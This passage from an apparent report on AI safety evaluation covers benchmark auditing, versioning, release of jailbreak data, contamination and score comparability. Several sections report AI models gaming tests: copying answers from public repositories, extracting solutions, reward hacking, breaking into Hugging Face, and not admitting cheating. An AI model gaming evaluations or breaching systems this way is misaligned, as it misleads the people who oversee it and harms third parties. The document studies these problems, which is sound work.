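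The maintainers want people to stay responsible for code that agents write. Contributors must review and test it, and they must answer human reviewers in their own words. The automatic review of proposed changes does not run the code, so it cannot show whether the evaluation works. It ends with a notice that a human still has to approve the changes.

The best evidence on what agents can do here comes from using them to find faults in benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude that inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. Safety and alignment had the highest rate of the nine fields, at 42.2% of 3,900 tasks from 22 benchmarks, and about half of the problems there concerned scoring. These are the agent's own judgments, and the detailed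 comparisons with human findings covered coding and science benchmarks, so the 42.2% is best read as the share of tasks with suspected problems.

The agent's results are easier to judge on Terminal-Bench 2, the set of command-line tasks, because the maintainers had proposed fixes without seeing its work. Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate faults that the relevant fixes addressed. The agent found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. Ten of its 24 findings on those tasks did not fully match a fix, but they could still be correct. People reviewed 11 findings on seven other tasks and fully upheld eight.

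In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring code and environment. They found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that its authors later confirmed, although annotators and subject experts had already reviewed the benchmark several times. In one task, the instructions named one data file but the reference solution used another. Another task asked for molecules in a standard chemical notation, but the scorer looked for drug names, so it would have marked a correct answer wrong.

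An audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks with five models cost less than $15, compared with the £90,000 that Arcadia Impact wanted for a quarter. Deciding which findings are real costs more. Together, the models found 20 of the 24 faults that experts had identified. Wang and colleagues examined the findings of the best single model from that study, and only 38.7% exactly matched a known fault. Somebody who knows the field has to sort the rest into new faults and false alarms. Both studies used models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones will probably do better, but a team with 1.2 posts could still receive more plausible reports than it has time to judge.

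There is less evidence about porting and repair. The maintainers' instructions describe these jobs in detail but include no success rates. A wrong repair can do more harm than a missed fault, because it changes scores while appearing to improve them. The maintainers also develop their workflows with Claude Code, and Claude reviews the register, so it may overlook the same mistakes in review that it makes when writing an evaluation. Having another company's model do the second reading would cost little.

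### One error in many scores

In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, the maintainers warn that a central repository like theirs could become a single point of failure and spread errors in its code to everyone who uses it. They also worry that researchers might all run the same tests and miss important capabilities. An error could have spread through Cybench, because the US government's evaluators reportedly based their version on the copy in Inspect Evals. If that copy had rejected some correct answers, British and American testers could both have underestimated the same model's hacking ability.

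Version numbers make errors in an evaluation easier to trace. Whenever contributors raise a task's version number, they must explain the change in the evaluation's changelog. When someone discovers an error, a team can search its logs for the affected version to see which results it needs to redo.

Inspect Evals suggests two ways to restore a fair comparison after such a change. A team can rerun its older models on the new version, or install the old version to test its new models. Using the old version is reasonable if the change only extended a time limit. If the change fixed a scoring error, the old version still contains that error, so the team should rerun the older models even if that costs more.

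The version number of the whole package is a poor guide to whether scores have changed. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* requires a new major version when an evaluation is removed, but counts a fix to a scorer as a patch, the smallest kind of release. An update from 0.30.0 to 0.30.1 could therefore change every score on a benchmark. Users need to check the task's own version, and anyone who publishes a score should state it, because a reader who sees only "60% on Cybench" can't tell whether a later fix affects that figure.

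Versioning also works only if people notice what has changed. If the owner of an unpinned dataset edits it, the task's version stays the same because the code hasn't changed. A changelog helps only those who read it, and the teams most affected by a fault may have finished testing months earlier. The maintainers could list faulty versions and have Inspect check the list at the start of each run, much as package managers warn about versions with known security holes.

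The register limits how far some errors can spread. Users install each evaluation separately, so a bad update to one does not affect the others. The fixed commit keeps out the author's later changes, including fixes, until somebody updates the link. A fault in Inspect itself would still affect every evaluation that relies on the faulty part, whether in the package or the register.

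## Should harmful material and test answers be released openly?

A team needs the original test items, and often the models' replies, to rerun a benchmark, try a second judge or compare two scorers item by item. But publishing them lets anyone copy any harmful text they contain. Model developers may also train on the items, either deliberately or because their software collected them from the web, and a model's score then partly reflects how well it remembers the test.

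Publishing a benchmark can spread harmful material or let models train on the test questions, and a benchmark can have one of these problems without the other. A BBQ question about a grandfather and his phone is harmless to read, but training on it can make a model's score unreliable. Working instructions for a weapon would be dangerous even if no model ever trained on them.

### Harmful replies in public repositories

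Chu and colleagues tested whether 31 safety benchmarks run and checked their repositories for guidance on responsible use. Only two (6%) had appropriate guidance. Most of the benchmark papers discuss ethics, but someone who finds the code through a search may never open the paper.

Chu and colleagues' main example is JailbreakBench, whose developers keep the results of attacks on four models in a separate public repository. Chu and colleagues counted 1,803 stored responses there, 940 of which (52%) the repository marks as successful jailbreaks. The responses were in plain files, with no warning or access control, under a licence that permits almost any reuse. The repository had 68 stars and eight forks, but neither figure shows whether anyone misused the material.

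Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) wanted to make research on jailbreaks reproducible, because many earlier papers had withheld their prompts. In *JailbreakBench*, they address the risk of publishing this material. They argue that the code for most attacks was already public, that anyone could find most of the information with a search engine, and that developers could train models on the jailbreaks to make them more resistant. They also shared their results with leading AI companies before publication. They wrote this well over a year before Chu and colleagues' criticism and do not appear to have published a reply.

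Other researchers have benefited from the release. Within two months of the first version, several groups, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, had used parts of the benchmark. Stanford AIMS's *JailbreakBench*, a page in a database of evaluation results, lists 2,001 items based on the released outputs and keeps different judges' verdicts separate. A researcher who distrusts one judge can rescore the same replies without attacking a model again.

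The argument about search engines is reasonable for common frauds but weaker for weapons, where a capable model might combine scattered facts into something a search would not find. The argument about training conflicts with the benchmark's purpose, because a model trained on the stored jailbreaks may resist those and still fail against new ones. None of the arguments is a reason to leave out a warning. In their checklist, Chu and colleagues ask for a prominent warning and guidelines for responsible use, neither of which would stop anyone from reproducing a score. A warning won't deter someone with bad intentions, though, so an author who thinks the material is dangerous has to restrict access to it.

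### How contamination changes a score

Contamination occurs when a model gets information about a benchmark's answers other than by using the ability the benchmark is meant to test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways this can happen. The examples below are invented.

| Route | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data includes a hacking challenge and its solution | Keep the items private |
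| Derivative | The challenge is private, but the training data includes the public bug report behind it | Control the sources, or write items that combine several |
| Temporal | An item asks for a forecast of something that happened before training ended | Ask about events that are still unresolved |
| Distributional | The challenge is new but follows a very familiar pattern | Vary the details and see whether the score falls |
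| Acquired | The model finds the solution during the test | Isolate the test and read the logs |

A private test set prevents only direct contamination. Acquired contamination depends on how each team runs the test, so a benchmark's author cannot rule it out for other teams. Of the 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations that Angulo and colleagues examined, only two fully described their controls against direct contamination, and none covered all five routes of contamination.

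Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous capabilities, and safer than it is on a test of refusals. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 24% of the invented benchmark's 200 harmful requests. Its developer then trains it to refuse a random half of the requests, and it learns nothing more general. The measured rate falls to about 12%, but the rate on new requests is still 24%.

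Jay of Inspect Evals suggests that before publishing an evaluation, authors ask themselves whether they would mind AI companies training on it. They might mind if it tests advanced mathematics but welcome the training if it tests moral reasoning. They might also welcome training on harmful requests if they hold back a second set to measure the result.

### Models that find the answers during a test

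In late 2025, CAISI searched its evaluation logs for cases where models had looked up solutions, and people checked each case. On Cybench's 40 hacking tasks, it found that GPT-5 had used a solution published online in three cases and o3 had in one. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice found a later version of the software that contained the fix. These numbers are small, but the search could have missed some cases. CAISI had also accidentally left one Cybench solution in a configuration file that agents could read, so cutting off internet access would not have kept every solution from them.

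Newer agents can also find published answers and copy them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run of SWE-bench Pro in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a feature to a public library catalogue. The agent downloaded the project's public repository, searched its history for the change that had added the feature, and copied the files. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), web-browsing agents recognised a benchmark's dataset in a public repository and copied the answers.

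Agents that search the web can find test answers much more often for older tests, because more websites have copied them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, gave an agent six sets of medical questions and let it search the web. It found answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set based on medical entrance exams, and to about 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA, it got 97.5% of the questions right when it had found only the answer and other signs of the benchmark, compared with 87.3% overall.

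Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those where its searches returned no benchmark-related pages. This gap probably overstates the effect of copied answers, because the agent found explicit answers to only three questions, which could have added two points at most. The rest may reflect differences in difficulty or chance.

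Anthropic found a smaller effect when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. An improved check flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged answers. It got five right on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. BrowseComp requires web access, so evaluators have to block particular pages instead of disconnecting the model.

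Attempts to get round a test are more common than these corrections suggest. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model checked sometimes attempted to cheat on the institute's hacking tests. According to The Decoder, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures include web searches, attempts to extract solutions from the test software, and attacks on systems outside the task. The institute's staff read the transcripts by hand, and to their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published results. Asking the models was not a reliable substitute, because they did not consistently admit to cheating.

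In the most serious case, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune reports that the models were looking for a benchmark's answers, but Angulo and colleagues cite an independent investigation that found the attack was aimed at the scorer. Either way, a benchmark's author can't assume that a password or a disconnected network will always keep a capable agent away from the answers.

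### Six ways to release a test

| Option | Who can reproduce the score | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain public files | Anyone | Model developers, not to train on the items |
| Encrypted answers with a public key | Anyone who uses the key | Developers, and every user not to repost the decrypted text |
| Public files with a marker string | Anyone | Developers, to look for the string and remove the files |
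| Gated download | People who accept the conditions or get approval | The owner, to grant access fairly, and users, to keep to the conditions |
| Private test set | The holder and anyone it admits | The holder, to write sound items and score them correctly |
| Rotation | Anyone, once the organiser releases the items | The organiser, until that release |

Plain files are the best choice for harmless items when training on them would do little damage. Plain files also let outsiders find mistakes. FutureHouse's researchers could dispute answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions.

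With encryption, the author publishes a scrambled file and its key, and the library unscrambles the answers when it loads them. Software that collects web pages for training then gets only meaningless text. Encrypting harmful replies would also stop people from coming across them by accident. However, an agent that can run code may find the key and decrypt the file. The protection also fails for everyone if one user posts a readable copy.

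A marker string, often called a canary string, is a long random sequence that the author puts in every file. It is unrelated to the canary tests that warn of upstream changes. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Adding the string takes the author almost no effort, but the method fails if a developer doesn't search or if someone copies the questions without the string. It also doesn't stop an agent from finding the file during a test.

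A gated download is available only to users who meet the owner's conditions. For example, the owner of *JBRL robustness eval*, a collection of jailbreak results on Hugging Face, requires users to share their contact details and agree to use the data only for evaluating and improving model safety. The gate keeps out casual visitors and most automatic collection. It also gives the owner a list of users, which the benchmark developers interviewed by Li, Tang and colleagues lacked. But unless the owner checks each applicant, a false name and an insincere promise may be enough to get in. A gate would be a sensible compromise for JailbreakBench's stored responses, because researchers could still rescore every reply.

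Keeping test sets private best protects against models being trained on them, but it also makes outside checks hardest. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, written by the maintainers of Inspect Evals, reports that getting results on private sets is difficult because each holder restricts access differently and no standard procedure exists. The paper proposes a central, trusted protocol for storing private sets and running models on them. This would reduce the number of separate arrangements, but everyone would depend on one operator's security and competence.

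Private test sets can also leak, because testing a company's hosted model usually requires sending the questions to the company's servers. The holder of the set can withhold the answers, but when an item tests a harmful request, most of the item is the prompt itself. The holder therefore needs the company to agree not to keep the prompts or train on them.

A benchmark kept private can still have unsound scoring. CVE-Bench tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, and CAISI uses a non-public version that combines some of the public tasks with private ones. On several tasks, models produced the effect the scorer checked for without exploiting the intended flaw. Outsiders might have noticed such loopholes in a public version, and CVE-Bench's developers have since released an update that closes several.

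Rotation keeps test items private only while they are in use. Under Li and colleagues' 2024 plan for Libra-Leaderboard, each quarterly round tests models on a sample of the safety datasets. The organisers then release all the test items from the previous round. Anyone can check an old round, but developers do not know exactly which items are in the current one. The check comes months late, when a company may already have changed or withdrawn the model.

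The scheme also protects new items better than old ones. Libra-Leaderboard began with 57 datasets, and its team had created only ten of them. Models may already have trained on many of the others, and hiding which ones are in the current round does not undo that. Scores from different rounds also aren't directly comparable, since a model may do better only because the new sample is easier. Running a few unchanged models in both rounds would help to distinguish an easier sample from real improvement.

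### What authors can share when the items stay closed

An author who withholds the items can still publish the scorer, the judge's instructions, the full configuration and harmless substitute items, so that others can run the benchmark from start to finish. Chao and colleagues wrote 100 benign requests on the same topics as their 100 harmful ones to check whether models refuse too often. A closed benchmark could release similar benign requests as its substitutes. Other people could use these to find broken packages or a faulty prompt template, but not to check whether the judge recognises harmful replies.

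The author can also publish each model's result on every item, with an arbitrary identifier in place of the text. The earlier comparison of models A and B needed only the number of requests on which each was unsafe, so readers could repeat it without seeing the requests. If the author labels each item with a broad category and shows which items are variants of one another, readers can calculate clustered standard errors and check whether copyright requests cause most of the variation.

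For some subjects, a benchmark's author can release the procedure that generates the test items and keep only the current set private. Other teams can then produce their own sets and check whether models get similar scores. Angulo and colleagues recommend this because fresh items help against direct, temporal and distributional contamination. The approach suits arithmetic problems or simulated office tasks better than weapons questions, because a procedure for generating weapons questions could be as dangerous as the questions themselves.

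Finally, the author can publish a checksum of the closed file before testing begins. If the items later become public or an auditor sees them, anyone with the file can use the checksum to confirm that it hasn't changed. A checksum doesn't show whether the items are good, so the author should also let an outside reviewer read them, mark a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and publish how often their marks differ from the judge's.

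## Can readers compare the safety scores that different groups publish?

To compare two groups' scores, a reader needs to know that both tested the same model on the same items, with similar settings and the same scoring rule. Published results rarely include enough detail to check this. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked for these details in about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

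### An audit of 102,000 results

Reuel and colleagues took the results from Every Eval Ever, a public database that combines converted logs from evaluation libraries, scores copied from leaderboards, and contributions from researchers. For 211 of the benchmarks, they added descriptions that a language model had written from papers and dataset pages.

They then had to match names, because one model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". Their software looks for each name in a list of known variants, tries again without capitals and punctuation, and finally removes a few common endings. In samples of 200 names of each kind, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. The benchmark figure is low enough to affect the findings, because merging two different benchmarks creates a false disagreement, and splitting one benchmark in two hides the fact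 that two groups reported it.

The audit's minimum for reproducibility on an ordinary benchmark is to report the temperature and the maximum reply length. For agent benchmarks, the minimum also includes the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. This standard is low because it doesn't require the prompt, the provider, the judge or the dataset version, but few results met it.

| Finding | Share | Out of |
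|---|---|---|
| At least one minimum setting missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Maximum length missing | 95.6% | The same combinations |
| Temperature missing | 93.9% | The same combinations |
| Reported by one party only | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores more than 5% of the scale apart | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores from several organisations |

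The last row covers only 181 groups, so it is easy to misread. About 900 pairs had results from more than one party, and 7.2% of those pairs had a gap above the threshold. For most of the 900, the parties probably reported different metrics or different parts of the benchmark, so their results couldn't be compared.

The 5% threshold also does not account for chance. With the within-item variance of 0.05 used earlier, two identical set-ups would differ by more than five points about 2.5% of the time on 200 items, but 32% of the time on 40 items. Chance is unlikely to explain all 94 gaps, though it could explain some of those on small benchmarks. Wrongly matched scores could explain others. For example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two scores may belong to different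 models.

Only one of the audit's findings covers safety benchmarks separately. Model developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety results, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. This suggests that outsiders reported most of the safety scores in the database, but each score may come from a single outside group, with no one else having checked it. Developers also tend to put safety results in model cards, which a database built largely from logs and leaderboards may miss. The 96.5% and 51.9% figures describe AI evaluation in general, because the audit has no separate safety figures for missing settings or disagreement.

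### Settings lost in collection

An evaluator may have published a setting even if the database leaves that field blank. For example, Reuel and colleagues print a record of GPT-4o's results on a set of HELM benchmarks. The record lists both the library's version and the model's provider as "unknown", but it came from a leaderboard's summary file. HELM also releases item-by-item records of its runs, which might contain more information.

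The comparison between developers and outsiders has the same weakness. For 180 pairs with results from both, the outsiders' entries contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained 0.0%. But some developers, such as Liquid AI, do describe how they run their tests, which suggests that the zero is at least partly due to settings being lost when results were added to the database.

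Another headline figure, the audit's low median score for documentation, mostly reflects how many benchmarks had a machine-written description, rather than how well benchmark authors document their work. The audit scores each benchmark on 28 fields, and the median score is 10.7%, or three fields. But 424 of the 635 benchmarks had no machine-written description to fill the other fields. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 has results, those with a description averaged 93%, and the rest averaged 11%.

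People using the database still can't compare two scores without the settings, no matter who omitted them. They can follow the link to the original source to look for the settings before making a comparison.

### The Every Eval Ever format

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the database's format, which uses one structured text file for each run. The table shows the file's main fields, with values for a university's run of the invented benchmark of 200 harmful requests.

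| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `source_metadata` | Who reported the result, their relationship to the developer, and whether it comes from a run or a document | A university, third party, own run |
| `eval_library` | The library and its version | Inspect and its version number |
| `model_info` | The model, its developer, and the hosting company or inference program | example-org/example-model on vLLM |
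| `source_data` | The dataset and split | example-lab/harmful-requests, test |
| `generation_config` | Temperature, maximum length and similar settings | 0 and 1,024 tokens |
| `metric_config` | What the number means, its range, and whether lower is better | Share refused, 0 to 1, higher is better |
| `score_details` | The score | 0.905 |
| `_samples.jsonl` | An optional second file with each item's prompt, reply and score | 200 lines |

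The metric field matters because the same result can be reported as different numbers. One group could report that a model refused 90.5% of requests and another that it complied with 9.5%, and a program that collected both numbers without recording whether higher is safer would treat them as very different results. Batzner and colleagues found a similar problem with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. From the same output, Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 if the calculation divides by tokens and 8.79 if it divides by words, and papers often report "perplexity" without saying which they used.

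Contributors rarely have to fill in the fields by hand. Converters for Inspect, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness copy the contents of a finished log into the matching fields of the summary file. If the log contains individual items, they write the second file too. The converters don't rerun the benchmark, so they can't recover a setting that the library never logged. An automatic check then confirms that the required fields are present and have the right type, but it doesn't verify that the contents are true.

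The format accepts incomplete records, because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. Contributors can't alter a record after it is added. If two groups report different scores, the database keeps both. The language model LLaMA 65B, for example, has MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8, which came from different evaluation libraries.

The format still has no good place for some information. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* includes a comment that an average over a set of benchmarks looks the same as a score on one of them. Another comment concerns systems that pass work between several models, which the format does not yet support. A real record for GPQA Diamond, printed by Reuel and colleagues, names the dataset and split but not the revision, so readers can't tell from it which version of the questions the evaluator used.

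### Evidence of uptake

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever, a database of AI evaluation results, in February 2026. By 4 May, it held more than 200,000 results from over a hundred contributions, originally in 31 formats. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* later put the total at about 230,000 results and estimated that reproducing them would cost up to $370,000. Reusing even some of them could save small research groups a lot of money.

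These totals are weak evidence of adoption, because the project's own members can add thousands of results in an afternoon by copying a large leaderboard, without its owner doing anything. A more convincing sign is that developers outside the project, who work on AI features for the website management system Drupal, have proposed using the format for their own test results. The Evaluation Cards audit also depends on the format, but several people worked on both projects.

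OpenEval, another public collection of item-level results, has a competing format and its own converter for HELM. This isn't a serious problem yet, because translating between two common formats is much easier than translating between 31. Getting evaluators to supply the settings is harder. Giving each of the 31 formats equal weight, Batzner and colleagues found that, on average, only 23% of a format's results included the temperature.

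### Public logs and independent reruns

Some groups publish much more than a summary. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) explains that readers can open the group's runs in Inspect's log viewer and see the prompt, reply and score for every question, which is enough for the paired comparison described earlier. Visitors must solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs, so that the questions don't end up in training data. At the time, the public code could differ slightly from the code used for the runs, though Epoch AI's internal system linked each result to the exact code version.

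Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond scores that developers published for eight leading models with scores from its own runs and found no statistically significant difference. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and GPT-5's was 1.2. Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

None of the eight gaps would exceed the audit's threshold, in contrast to the audit's 51.9%. But the comparison includes only one model from each developer, and Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so it could miss an exaggeration of a few points. It also leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the ten-point gap described earlier. The result may not extend to safety benchmarks, because GPQA Diamond, unlike some of them, needs no judge model.

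### What the guidance asks evaluators to report

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside evaluators to start by stating what they want to show. Like Epoch AI, the playbook favours a standard set-up for comparing models and the strongest realistic one for finding out what a model can do. It also says that comparisons should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and that tests of safeguards should use the strongest attack within the expected attacker's means. A score produced for one of these purposes can be misleading when used for another.

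OpenAI also wants reports to include the budget, the tools, the safeguards in place and the checks for cheating, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. These checks can change a result substantially. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After people reviewed the runs and METR excluded successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

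OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and its guidance asks them to include a baseline run in its own coding agent, Codex. That is reasonable for measuring what users can do, but it would be a poor rule for comparing companies if a competitor's model works better in another agent. The guidance also doesn't try to settle how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave.

Government guidance covers even less of AI safety. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, and to record the model version, provider, code commit, prompts and settings. It recommends a shared library such as Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, partly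 to avoid mistakes in custom code. But it covers tests of what models can do and excludes refusal tests, agent tests and tests of a model's inclinations. It would therefore not cover the benchmark of 200 harmful requests.

One of the Network's recommendations could make scores harder to compare. It advises evaluators to adjust prompts on one part of a benchmark and report results on a separate part, typically 20–30% of the items, so that they don't tune the prompt to the test. On a benchmark of 200 items, this leaves 40 to 60 for the final score. Two groups that make their own splits will also report on different items under the same benchmark name. They should at least publish the identifiers of the items they used, or preferably agree on one split. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning.

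The Network builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US government draft whose practices NIST presents as voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and the Network's July guidance still links to the draft version. In a separate publication, NIST AI 800-3, CAISI used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show that a more detailed statistical model can often estimate uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

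### Four benchmarks, four rankings

If every evaluator followed all of this advice, readers would know exactly how each group got its score. But one benchmark could still rank a model among the safest while another ranked it among the most dangerous.

To test this, Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of the 40 agent safety benchmarks they had catalogued. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it follows an attacker's instructions hidden in the material it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules when under pressure to meet a target. The table shows results for five of the models, and higher scores mean less safe behavior.

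| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues measured the agreement among the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so the rankings agreed no more than random rankings would.

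The AgentDojo column needs checking before anyone relies on this result. Three leading models scored 100% for following the attacker's instructions in AgentDojo and 0% in InjecAgent, although both test the same weakness. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% scores to capable agents that follow all instructions, including hidden ones, but that doesn't explain the 0% scores. They calculated the column as one minus AgentDojo's "security" value. If that value already counts successful attacks, the column shows the share of attacks that failed.

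Kendall's W depends heavily on the direction of that column. Recalculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19 with the column as printed and 0.56 with it reversed. A value of 0.56 would mean moderate agreement that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.01). Until someone confirms the column's direction, the 0.10 figure is weak evidence that safety benchmarks have nothing in common.

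Some of the disagreement remains without AgentDojo. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the safer models on AgentHarm but had the second-highest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench. Llama 4 Maverick had by far the worst result on InjecAgent but the second-best on ODCV-Bench. The samples are small, with 50 items per model on AgentHarm and InjecAgent, but the gap between 42% and 0% is too wide to be chance.

These results conflict only if a reader treats each benchmark as a measure of safety in general. A model can refuse harmful tasks and still break rules to meet a target. Someone choosing a model to read customers' emails should look mainly at the tests of hidden instructions, while someone choosing one for an agent with a sales target should look at a test like ODCV-Bench. Averaging the four scores would hide the results that each of them needs.

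### Does the score measure safety?

A reproducible score is valid only if it measures what people take it to measure. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for both reproducibility and validity.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 benchmarks and found more problems with validity than with reproducibility. Only one of its ten recommendations is mainly about reproducibility. It classed 81% of the benchmarks as testing only risks that their authors knew about and had defined in advance, so a model could pass all of these and still fail in a new way. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, which counts a rude joke and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those had a principled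 basis for their levels.

A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. The review combines Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates with the share of such requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times higher for sexual content. But sexual requests were also far more common. Multiplying the published rates gives about 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million queries and about 9,000 for sexual content, a ratio of roughly 800. (The review's own table gives a lower figure for sexual content, apparently because it swapped two rows.)

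This calculation estimates how often users will see an unsafe reply better than the raw refusal rate does, but it doesn't measure harm. One detailed reply to a suicidal teenager could do more harm than thousands of explicit stories. For very rare requests, such as help with a biological weapon, the estimate would be close to zero even if a single successful request could be catastrophic. Evaluators therefore have to judge how severe each failure is, even when they use a standard format.

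### How shared records expose disagreement

Better reporting could make the problem worse if readers mistake it for better measurement. A benchmark's record could have all 28 fields filled in even if the benchmark tests the wrong thing. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a complete record as proof of a good evaluation, so they give no grades.

The stronger argument for shared tools is that they make bad measurements easier to find. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks, converted the old and new results to the same format, and compared them item by item. On one benchmark, the two runs contained different questions because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. On another, the official replies from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced text. Comparing averages might have shown a gap in each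 case, but comparing individual items showed the cause.

The same approach would probably settle the AgentDojo question. The format requires only a record of whether a lower value is better and a file with each agent's actions, not a new experiment. Li and colleagues have released the results of their comparison. If those include the transcripts, a reader can open a run that counts as unsafe and see whether the agent obeyed the attacker.
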